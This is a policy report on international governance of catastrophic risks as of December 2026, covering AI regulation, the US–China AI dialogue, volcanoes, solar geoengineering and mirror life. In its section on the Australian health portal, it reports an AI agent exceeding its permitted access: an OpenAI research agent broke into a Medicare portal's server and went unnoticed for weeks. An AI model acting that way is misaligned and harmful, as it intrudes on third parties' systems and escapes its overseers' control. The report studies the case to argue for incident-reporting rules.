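The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is much stricter. Its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. They cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so a Californian or Chinese developer must comply or stay out of a market of about 450 million people.

The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses one. Developers must test such a model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluations of a model, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover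 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies rarely train a separate model for Europe, so the tests they run for the EU may also protect people elsewhere. However, they can delay or withhold their newest products from Europe. The law also excludes military uses and research before a model reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers a model that a company uses only internally. The EU can also do little about a developer with no European customers. The world's strongest AI regulator could therefore have no authority over the most dangerous project.

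### Testing institutes and summits

Several governments have their own institutes for testing advanced models. Britain's has evaluated more than 30 systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). In November 2024, ten members including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union formed an international network of these institutes. The members have run joint tests of AI agents and published agreed methods for automated testing, which is useful because laboratories that test the same model differently can reach different conclusions.

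The network can only advise. Its members mostly test what companies choose to show them, and they can't stop a release. China was not a founding member. The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already done the same, which suggests their governments wanted to stress other goals.

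The network grew out of a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to hold back any model they couldn't keep below them. At the Paris summit in 2025, the American and British governments declined to sign the declaration, and by the New Delhi summit in 2026 most of the attention had moved to investment and access. None of the declarations is binding, and nobody inspects the companies to see whether they keep their promises.

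China has been building an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it. Its aims include making AI safe and fair, but it is too early to tell whether it will do more than hold meetings and share technology.

### Washington and Beijing

The Standard reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. An agreement between those two governments alone could therefore cover most of the machines capable of training a very powerful model.

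Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that he wanted to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. When the leaders met again in Washington in September, they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports a similar account from China, although China's foreign ministry was careful about Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said only that it respected the American wording.

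The channel is still mostly a plan. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted in September that the White House had set no starting date and had not explained which incidents would justify a call or what each side would disclose. In November Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two governments were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release.

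Experts who spoke to VOA had different ideas of what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The governments would issue frequent warnings about small events under Triolo's test and very few warnings under Chan's.

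Triolo also pointed out that before either government could pass on information about serious incidents, it would need a national system that makes its big AI companies report them. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might be about as much as the relationship would allow, because China believes it can still catch up.

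The dialogue can't bind either country or inspect anything. A warning channel could still be useful, since a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid might otherwise assume it is under attack.

### Eight jobs for an international body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published a few months before the Bletchley summit, listed eight functions that international bodies might perform. Its eleven authors included academics and staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of the functions are meant to spread the benefits of AI and others to control its dangers. The paper found international efforts on only three of the eight. The table compares its findings with the position in December 2026.

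| Function | In 2023 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support research on AI safety | Only exploratory plans | Partly filled by the network of institutes |
| Build agreement on benefits and risks | Early work by the OECD, the G7 and others | Filled by the UN panel, though governments may ignore it |
| Develop advanced AI jointly | Nobody | Unfilled; companies do it |
| Give more countries access to AI | Nobody | Barely filled; UN resolutions and the new Shanghai organisation |
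| Set safety standards | Early work by industrial standards bodies | Partly filled; binding in the EU, voluntary in most other places |
| Help countries apply the standards | Very little | Barely filled; some training and shared tools |
| Monitor compliance | Nobody | Unfilled worldwide; the European AI Office does it for its own market |
| Control inputs such as chips | American, Japanese and Dutch export controls | Unfilled by any international body; national export controls only |

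Most of the progress is in research and discussion. Ho and colleagues expected monitoring to be especially hard across major geopolitical divides, and so far they have been right. Monitoring may also have mattered less in 2023, when there were hardly any agreed standards to monitor.

Export controls are the strongest restriction on the list, but no international body is involved in them. The United States and its allies use them against China, which doesn't regard them as a shared safety measure. They may slow a rival's AI development, but they don't limit what American companies build.

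### How prepared governments are

National governments are still responsible for most of the work of preventing and handling AI accidents. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, assessed how ready 24 of them were, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Australia. It checked public laws, budgets, test results and official notices up to 31 August 2026 against 130 detailed indicators, grouped these into 22 broader ones, and counted the countries with "relatively stable arrangements" for each.

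| Arrangement | Countries, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating technical standards | 16 |
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Disclosing information and recording safety commitments | 10 |
| Warning other countries and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controlling how developers deploy risky systems | 5 |

Governments are evidently better at writing standards than at finding out when something has gone wrong. Richer countries did better overall, but the lower-income group had only three countries, too few to support a firm comparison.

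The assessment relies on public documents, which can lead researchers to credit a government for a reporting law that nobody obeys or to miss effective work that the government keeps secret. It also leaves out military AI. Most of the writing group works at Chinese institutions, and companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent contributed, but the assessment does not rank the countries, which removes one obvious temptation to bias. Its finding on incident reports also agrees with other evidence.

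There is no official worldwide count of AI accidents. The closest substitute is a database of news stories kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, and the 2026 count had passed the 2025 total by the end of August. Some of the increase may reflect more press attention. The database also misses any break-in that a company keeps secret.

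Companies are also better prepared to prevent accidents than to respond to them together. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) finds that the leading developers' safety policies contain plenty about testing models and holding them back, but little about what companies, governments and power grid operators should do together once a dangerous system is loose. He attributes this to the fact that each company would pay for its own preparations while everyone else shared the benefit, so they all do too little. He argues that people may not have the most important conversations until an emergency is under way.

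### The break-in at the Australian health portal

A small accident in 2026 shows how warnings are now passed on. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the accident from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of other files and left a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent opened patient records.

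| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal, and nobody notices |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
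| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His government plans an AI safety law for 2027.

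No treaty required OpenAI or the American government to notify any international body, or even Australia. The UN panel doesn't receive incident reports. Australia belongs to the network of testing institutes, but its institute found out only after a minister's adviser asked by text message whether anyone had contacted it. The European law requires serious incidents, such as deaths or major damage to infrastructure, to be reported to Brussels. The US–China channel, even once it works, will not serve third countries.

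By contrast, a government must report a dangerous nuclear accident without delay, and a serious outbreak within three days of the first urgent report. If OpenAI had been given three days from 12 August, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Both systems also require each government to name a contact available at all hours, so a message to that person would not have spent a day and a half in a public inbox.

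But a deadline would not have helped during the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. A reporting rule would therefore also need to require companies to monitor agents while they work. It is also hard to decide how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Australian officials rated this one as low impact, so a treaty limited to grave accidents, as the nuclear one is, would not have covered it. Yet engineers learn a lot from minor failures, and this one showed that an AI agent with an ordinary research task could break into a government server without anyone intending it.

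Another difficulty, according to Mengesha, is that AI incidents have no accepted scale and vary so much that one may be hard to write. By contrast, doctors can usually agree on what counts as a case of Ebola, and nuclear engineers have a standard scale for accidents.

### Should the rules be binding?

One argument for binding international rules is that national regulation may not be enough, because people can use AI products, and suffer from accidents, in countries that had no say over how companies built them (Ho and colleagues). Australia's parliament, for example, can regulate what OpenAI sells in Sydney, but would find it much harder to control an experiment in San Francisco. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the same point and calls for the United Nations to be at the centre of any system.

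Competition is the other main reason. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and governments likewise fear falling behind each other. Voluntary promises are weakest under this kind of pressure. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, a leading developer, allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor reaches the same level of capability without them. That is understandable for a single firm, but if every firm had such a clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all.

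UN officials and many scientists want "red lines", meaning things that no AI system may do and no developer may allow. Since 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a treaty by 2026 against weapons that select and kill people without human control. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed a broader appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Candidates for a ban include systems that copy themselves without permission and systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. With less than a month left, governments are going to miss the 2026 deadline.

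Some AI companies have also asked for international control. In 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI, with the authority to inspect systems and require audits. Some suspicion is reasonable, because a company gives up nothing by asking for a world body while no government is negotiating one, and strict rules can keep out smaller competitors. But the companies know their own systems best, and they would be the ones inspected.

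The American government is the largest obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". American officials think that such control would slow innovation, and that rivals could use it to restrain the United States while ignoring it themselves. A treaty without the country that has three quarters of the top computing power would have a serious gap in its membership, like the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

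American officials also have a point about rivals who cheat, because compliance would be difficult to check. An AI model is a file, so someone who steals it can easily copy it. Training a leading model is much harder to hide than copying one, since it takes a huge data centre, thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could probably verify a limit on the largest training projects if governments let them in, but they would have little hope of verifying what people do with existing models. Researchers are working on chips that could prove how someone has used them, but no government has yet relied on one for a treaty.

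Ho and colleagues add that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a project that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in four years, which many more groups could afford. Part of the saving comes from methods that need less computing, so models of the same standard could also fall below a fixed computing threshold like the European one. A detailed technical treaty that took ten years to negotiate might be out of date before it took effect.

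This is a strong argument against writing technical details into a treaty, but not against every binding rule. The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose, and that ban has kept up with fifty years of biology. A duty to report accidents would be simpler still, because it wouldn't limit what anyone builds or require agreement on how dangerous AI is. Governments negotiated the nuclear version within months of Chernobyl. Some companies would conceal accidents anyway, just as some governments conceal outbreaks. Even so, it is hard to see what the United States would lose by promising to tell its allies when an American AI system has broken into their computers.

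### Military AI

The main arrangements, which are the Council of Europe's treaty, the European law and the UN panel, all exclude military AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN convention on conventional weapons, but they decide by consensus there, so a single military power can block a treaty. Existing law still applies to armed forces that use AI. For instance, commanders may not deliberately attack civilians, whatever software they use. But that law has no specific rules on how much control a person must keep, or how reliable a system must be before an army may use it. This gap is likely to be the last to close, because the states with the most advanced military AI have the least interest in letting outsiders test it.

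### Coverage by function

International coverage of AI was much better in December 2026 than in 2019, but nearly all the improvement was in assessment and in European law. The judgments below concern catastrophic risks, not everyday harms such as fraud.

| Function | Who performs it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | The UN panel; national testing institutes | Fair for civilian AI, though assessors depend on companies for access. No international body assesses military AI (mandate gap) |
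| Make rules | The EU; the Council of Europe; companies' own policies | Weak. No global rule limits the development of dangerous systems (rule gap), and the United States rejects global governance (membership gap) |
| Verify | The European AI Office for models on its market; institutes, by invitation | Partial in Europe, absent worldwide (verification gap) |
| Enforce | The European Commission; national regulators | Partial in Europe, where the powers are new. Absent worldwide (enforcement gap) |
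| Warn | Companies, when they choose to; the US–China channel, once it works | Very weak. No global duty to report an accident (rule gap) and no body to receive reports (mandate gap) |
| Respond | Companies; national cybersecurity agencies | Weak. No international body has the task of leading a response (mandate gap) |
| Recover | No specific body | Absent (mandate gap) |

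## Threats that no body is responsible for

Artificial intelligence at least has a UN panel and a yearly forum, but governments have set up neither for very large volcanic eruptions, solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth) or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Nobody can prevent an eruption, so an international body would mostly have to monitor volcanoes, issue warnings and prepare. Someone would have to decide to start solar geoengineering or create mirror life, and no international body currently has clear authority to forbid either.

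### How often very large volcanoes erupt

Volcanologists grade eruptions on a scale where each whole step means ten times as much erupted material. A super-eruption, magnitude 8 or more, throws out at least a trillion tonnes of rock and ash. Its sulphur would form a haze high in the atmosphere that could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world for several years. The most recent was in New Zealand about 25,000 years ago.

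Rhodes and Kemp's figure of one super-eruption every 17,000 years, or a chance of about 0.6% per century, is also the best estimate that Jonathan Rougier and colleagues published in 2018. Geologists have found and dated few such eruptions, so Rougier's range is wide, from one in 5,200 years to one in 48,000. Even at one in 48,000 years, super-eruptions would be several times as frequent as globally catastrophic asteroid impacts.

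Much of the newer work concerns eruptions of magnitude 7. Air Quality News quotes Lara Mani, a risk researcher at Cambridge, as saying that ice cores suggest a one-in-six chance of such an eruption in the next hundred years. In 2018, Christopher Newhall and colleagues estimated a similar rate of one or two per thousand years. Mani and the volcanologist Michael Cassidy also wrote that large eruptions are "hundreds of times more likely" over the next century than asteroid and comet impacts combined, according to ScienceAlert.

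A magnitude 7 eruption would be a disaster, but probably not a global catastrophe. The last one, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, killed tens of thousands of people nearby, and crops failed in Europe and North America the following summer. The one-in-six figure is therefore a poor measure of the risk of a global catastrophe.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cassidy and Mani note that Toby Ord and others rate the existential risk from volcanoes at 100 times that from asteroids and comets. Extinction still looks very unlikely. Archaeologists reported in 2018 that people on the South African coast lived through the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, one of the largest known. But those people gathered shellfish and lived in small groups. Eight billion people now depend on a few grain harvests, so a famine that killed a tenth of them seems much more plausible than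 extinction.

### Who watches volcanoes

National observatories do most volcano monitoring. The World Organization of Volcano Observatories had 80 members in 33 countries, by Rhodes and Kemp's 2019 count. The organization belongs to an association of scientists and can't require any government to monitor a volcano. A linked database collects records of volcanic unrest to improve predictions, but contributors can keep new data private for two years. Asteroid observers, by contrast, share their measurements almost at once.

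Airlines are better protected from volcanic eruptions than people on the ground are. Nine Volcanic Ash Advisory Centres track ash clouds and report their positions to pilots. Governments set them up in the 1990s, after ash stopped every engine on two jumbo jets in the 1980s. Aviation also has a common colour code for dangerous volcanoes, but each country devises its own alert levels for the public. Level 3 is the second-highest level in Indonesia but the middle one in Japan. The difference hardly matters to people who know their local system, but it could confuse foreign governments trying to judge how serious a crisis is.

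Volcano monitoring is uneven. The University of Cambridge reported in 2022 that only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer near them, and that only about a third of those data had reached the global database. By then, volcanologists had been asking for a dedicated satellite for over twenty years. Dozens of dangerous volcanoes may also remain unidentified, especially in Southeast Asia, because researchers have taken too few samples from lake and sea beds.

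The US Geological Survey's volcano programme has recently had roughly $35 million a year, little more than a tenth of NASA's budget for planetary defence. This comparison leaves out what Japan, Italy, Indonesia and others spend on their own observatories, but most of that money goes to protecting people near particular volcanoes, and hardly any to preparing for worldwide effects. Mani called the underinvestment "simply reckless", according to the University of Birmingham. However, money can buy less safety from volcanoes than from asteroids, because nobody knows how to stop an eruption.

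A good warning can still save many lives. In 1991 Philippine and American scientists saw that Mount Pinatubo was about to erupt, and the authorities evacuated tens of thousands of people in time. The Americans came from a small programme that sends experts and equipment to countries facing a volcanic crisis. USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had long helped pay for the programme until the Trump administration closed the agency in 2025.

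No global organisation has a mandate to manage volcanic risk. Rhodes and Kemp found that UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, mentioned super-eruptions when describing its work on geological hazards but didn't seem to be doing anything about them. If scientists predicted a super-eruption, the country with the volcano would have to organise the evacuation, but nobody would be responsible for preparing other countries for failed harvests.

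### The dangers of dimming the sun

Sulphur from the eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. The leading proposal for solar geoengineering would imitate this effect by using aircraft to release sulphur dioxide about 20 km up, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board concluded in 2025 that such methods could cool the planet relatively quickly but might have many unintended consequences.

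One country could try to cool the planet alone by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a gradual programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford. But the effects would vary by region. Jim Haywood and colleagues found in 2013 that spraying only in the northern hemisphere could cause drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. A government facing famine might blame the country doing the spraying, even if the spraying hadn't caused the drought, and if both countries had nuclear weapons, their dispute could be more dangerous than the drought itself.

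The droplets fall out of the air within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them for as long as greenhouse gases stayed high. If the flights suddenly stopped, most of the warming they had held back would return within a decade or two. If a programme had been holding back 1°C and all of it returned in ten years, on top of the present warming of about a quarter of a degree per decade, temperatures would rise five times as fast as they do today. People, crops and forests would have very little time to adapt.

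Researchers call this "termination shock". In 2013 Seth Baum and colleagues described how a war or pandemic might ground the aircraft, leaving the survivors to face rapid warming as a second disaster. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine replied in 2018 that the shock should be fairly easy to avoid, because several countries could keep spare aircraft and would have months to restart the flights. Their argument is convincing for a strike or a change of government, but less convincing for a nuclear war, which might disable all those countries at once.

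### Two agreements that don't bind a civilian

The nearest thing to a treaty on solar geoengineering is the ENMOD Convention of 1976, which bans hostile environmental modification. Governments negotiated it after the United States tried to use rain as a weapon in the Vietnam War. Rhodes and Kemp think it worked, because American research into changing the weather had declined sharply by 1979. But members promised only not to use such techniques to harm each other, and the preamble endorses peaceful uses. The ban would not apply to a government that sprayed sulphur to cool its own cities, even if this caused crops to fail elsewhere, because the spraying would not be hostile.

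In 2010, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity decided that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until scientists understood it well enough to justify it and governments had properly considered the risks. They exempted small, controlled experiments. In 2016 they reaffirmed the decision and asked for more research. The decision, sometimes called a moratorium, isn't legally binding, and nobody can enforce it. The United States, one of the countries most likely to develop the technology, has never joined the convention.

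The general duty to prevent serious environmental harm, which the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2025, might help a little. A country that suffered a drought could argue that the spraying breached this duty, but it would have to show that the drought wasn't ordinary bad weather. Rhodes and Kemp doubted that customary law would deter anyone.

### Failed resolutions and private firms

Switzerland has twice proposed that the UN Environment Assembly, where environment ministers meet, study solar geoengineering, and it withdrew the proposal both times. In 2019 it proposed an assessment of the technology and how to govern it, but the United States and Saudi Arabia objected. In 2024 it proposed a group of experts, but African governments wanted firmer language against using the technology, and some opponents feared that a UN study would make solar geoengineering respectable.

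No government proposed another draft resolution on solar radiation modification (SRM) at the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025. *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) reports that delegates discussed the subject only informally, in corridors and side events. DSG, the non-profit where both authors work, had advised the assembly to arrange expert discussions instead of negotiating a formal outcome. Ministers passed 11 resolutions on other matters, including coral reefs and minerals (UN, 2025). They next meet in December 2027 (Power Shift Africa, *UNEA7*).

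Companies have moved faster. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide in 2022 and sells "cooling credits". After it launched two from Mexico, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. The amounts of gas were far too small to affect the climate. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is more serious. It raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle, which it says it would use only at the request of governments.

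A treaty binds a company only through the government of a country where the company operates. US federal law requires firms to report weather modification to the government but has no licensing system for solar geoengineering. Tennessee and Florida have banned solar geoengineering, but a firm can carry it out from another state.

### A ban, or research under rules?

In 2022 Frank Biermann and other academics called for an International Non-Use Agreement, under which governments would promise not to use solar geoengineering, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments or grant patents on it. The academics argue that today's institutions could never control the planet's temperature fairly, because powerful countries would choose the temperature and poor countries would have to live with the results. They also fear that governments and oil companies would use the prospect of cheap cooling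 as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. African environment ministers called for a non-use agreement in 2023.

Supporters of solar geoengineering research worry more that, after several deadly heatwaves, a desperate government might start spraying even if no one had studied the side effects. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended a research programme of $100 million to $200 million over five years, with public oversight and limits on outdoor tests. In 2023 more than 60 scientists, including the climatologist James Hansen, signed a letter in favour of research. Britain's research agency ARIA is now paying for some small outdoor experiments.

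Opponents of solar geoengineering research are right that it could create companies and officials with an interest in using the technology. Stardust's investors presumably expect a return. But a ban on experiments would stop the careful researchers first, and a government that had decided to spray could refuse to sign it. In 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a sensible compromise, a moratorium on use combined with rules for research. Neither camp wants anyone to start spraying now, so governments could agree to the moratorium without settling the argument about experiments.

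### Mirror life and the warning of 2024

Many of the molecules in living things have left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and uses right-handed sugars in its DNA. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which might be useful as drugs because the body can't easily break them down. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of these reversed molecules and would be able to reproduce.

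Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have unfamiliar shapes. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it, and many natural predators might be unable to digest it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that the bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients. But some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, so a hardy strain might still spread through soil, crops, animals and people with little to stop it.

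In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the signatories included two Nobel laureates and several people who had once hoped to build such organisms. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four leaders of an American government project on mirror cells. Scientists rarely campaign against their own research, which is a good reason to take the warning seriously.

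The warning about mirror bacteria concerns organisms that nobody has seen. According to Asimov Press, the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the accompanying report of about 300 pages. British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a mirror bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news. BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be working on a mirror organism and that experts think one is 10 to 30 years away.

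### What scientists and governments have agreed since

Scientific support for the warning has grown. Germany's biosafety committee examined the evidence in 2025 and backed the main findings. Participants at a 2025 conference in Asilomar, California, signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a worldwide moratorium. The Institut Pasteur in Paris held a conference on the subject in June 2025 and brought ethicists into the discussion.

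The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* (2026) similarly calls for international safeguards well before anyone can make a mirror organism. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few benefits from mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. None of these statements binds a government or a laboratory.

The United States has taken the firmest step. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the policy works through federal funding, and officials acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all American organisations would take a new law. Institutions without federal funds are only "strongly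 encouraged" to adopt similar checks, and the ban does not generally cover work done purely on computers. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life research.

In a poll of professionals in the field, described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, 27% supported banning research aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31% opposed a ban and 42% were unsure. However, 80% thought governments should already be considering rules.

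The hardest question is where a ban on mirror life should begin. According to the WHO, some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins, and a mirror version could make useful drugs much more cheaply. It would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. A ban that began with ribosomes would give more warning, but chemists would lose a valuable tool. If a ban covered only complete organisms, there might be little work left to do by the time anyone broke it.

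### Who could forbid a well-meant experiment?

The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon. It would probably not stop a biologist from making one to study the origin of life, because that purpose is peaceful. Members could declare that no peaceful purpose justifies making one, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them could block this. The World Health Organization and UNESCO can advise against the experiment but cannot forbid it. The UN Security Council might impose a ban if no permanent member vetoed it. For now, a privately funded scientist whose government allowed the experiment would not need anyone else's consent.

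A ban on mirror bacteria would need almost every capable country to join, since one laboratory's mistake could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose 50 laboratories could build a mirror bacterium, and each had an independent 1% chance of deciding it was safe. The chance that at least one went ahead would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. It also applies to solar geoengineering, but other countries could stop a spraying programme after it had started, whereas they might be unable to contain a bacterium after its release.

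Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a RAND report's argument that prevention must come before the first organism exists, because there may be few warning signs and no way to contain it afterwards. RAND recommends open scientific cooperation with China. The American policy of July 2026 makes that harder, because it bars federal money for life-science research in "countries of concern", which Huxiu says include China. The two governments could still discuss a ban, but their scientists would have fewer chances to learn what the other side was doing.

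### Is a missing body always a harm?

Scientists have so far held back from creating mirror life without any international authority requiring it. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes this to five conditions: researchers agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into creating the organisms, the field was small enough to coordinate, no government had staked its competitive position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. A new agency would have added little in 2024, when 38 scientists published a four-page warning, and might have taken years to issue a similar one.

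Those conditions may not last. Mirror-image drugs could attract investors, and cheaper laboratory methods could bring in people with no ties to the field's pioneers. The lack of an authority does little harm while hardly anyone could build a mirror organism, but governments will need one before the technology becomes easy to use. They probably have at least ten years, which is an unusually long warning.

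For volcanoes, the lack of a dedicated organisation matters less than the lack of instruments. An international body couldn't detect magma rising under an Indonesian volcano without a seismometer there. A small office would still be useful for agreeing common alert levels and persuading observatories to share data sooner, and probably no government would have a strong reason to object.

The lack of a responsible body is already doing harm in solar geoengineering, where companies are raising money and governments disagree about what those companies should be allowed to do. But a badly designed body could make matters worse. If a few rich countries ran it, they might use it to make their own spraying programme look internationally approved. Opponents of the Swiss proposals had reason to worry about this, but without an agreed procedure, a powerful country could spray without asking for approval.

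### Coverage by function

All three threats have mandate gaps, but in December 2026 their other weaknesses differed.

| Function | Very large eruptions | Solar geoengineering | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Partial. Many volcanoes lack instruments (capacity gap) | Partial. Scientists study it, but governments have not agreed on a UN assessment (mandate gap) | Fair for a new threat, though the evidence is theoretical |
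| Make rules | No common public alert levels (rule gap) | Binding rules cover hostile use, not civilian use (rule gap) | Binding rules cover weapons, not peaceful creation (rule gap) |
| Verify | Not applicable to the eruption itself | No inspectors, though satellites could probably see a large programme (verification gap) | Absent, and difficult in small laboratories (verification gap) |
| Enforce | Not applicable to the eruption itself | Absent internationally (enforcement gap) | Absent internationally; American scientists can lose federal funds (enforcement gap) |
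| Warn | Good for aircraft, uneven for people on the ground | No body has the task (mandate gap) | No body has the task (mandate gap) |
| Respond | National disaster agencies, with some foreign help | No body could order a programme to stop or keep it running safely (mandate gap) | Health agencies, without proven treatments (capacity gap) |
| Recover | No specific body (mandate gap) | No specific body (mandate gap) | No specific body (mandate gap) |

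## Coordination between bodies, and response after a catastrophe

No international body is responsible for helping societies recover from a nuclear war, a super-eruption or a pandemic far worse than COVID-19. Governments would have to improvise with agencies they created for smaller emergencies. The Global Challenges Foundation argues in its 2026 report that the main man-made risks are too closely connected for separate bodies to handle in isolation. Four parts of the United Nations could try to coordinate those bodies.

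### Four bodies with part of the job

The Security Council has the strongest powers, but a permanent member can veto their use. It deals only with threats to international peace, and its members can take months to agree on a response to a disaster. The Council passed its first resolution on COVID-19 on 1 July 2020, more than three months after the WHO called the disease a pandemic. China and the United States spent much of that time arguing over whether the text should mention the WHO. The resolution called for a pause in the world's wars, but most of the fighting continued.

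The Chief Executives Board brings together the heads of about 30 organisations, including the WHO, the World Bank and the IAEA, usually twice a year. The Secretary-General chairs it but can't give most of its members orders, because they answer to their own governing bodies. The Board could share out work in a slow crisis, but it has no relief teams, emergency fund or authority over governments.

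The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction works mainly before disasters happen. It promotes the Sendai Framework, in which governments set themselves seven voluntary targets for 2030, including fewer deaths and wider early warning. *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) counts 119 countries with early warning systems in 2025, up from 108 a year before.

On paper, the Sendai Framework is broad enough for a catastrophe, since it covers both rare and frequent disasters, and natural, biological and technological hazards. But a government could meet all seven targets without preparing for anything worse than a bad flood. Ordinary disasters also keep officials busy. The UN's deputy head put direct disaster losses at $202 billion a year, and total losses at more than $2.3 trillion including knock-on and environmental costs (Mohammed, 2025, *Disaster Risk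 Reduction Must Be 'at Heart of Our Efforts'*). The framework ends in 2030, and governments have not yet agreed on a successor.

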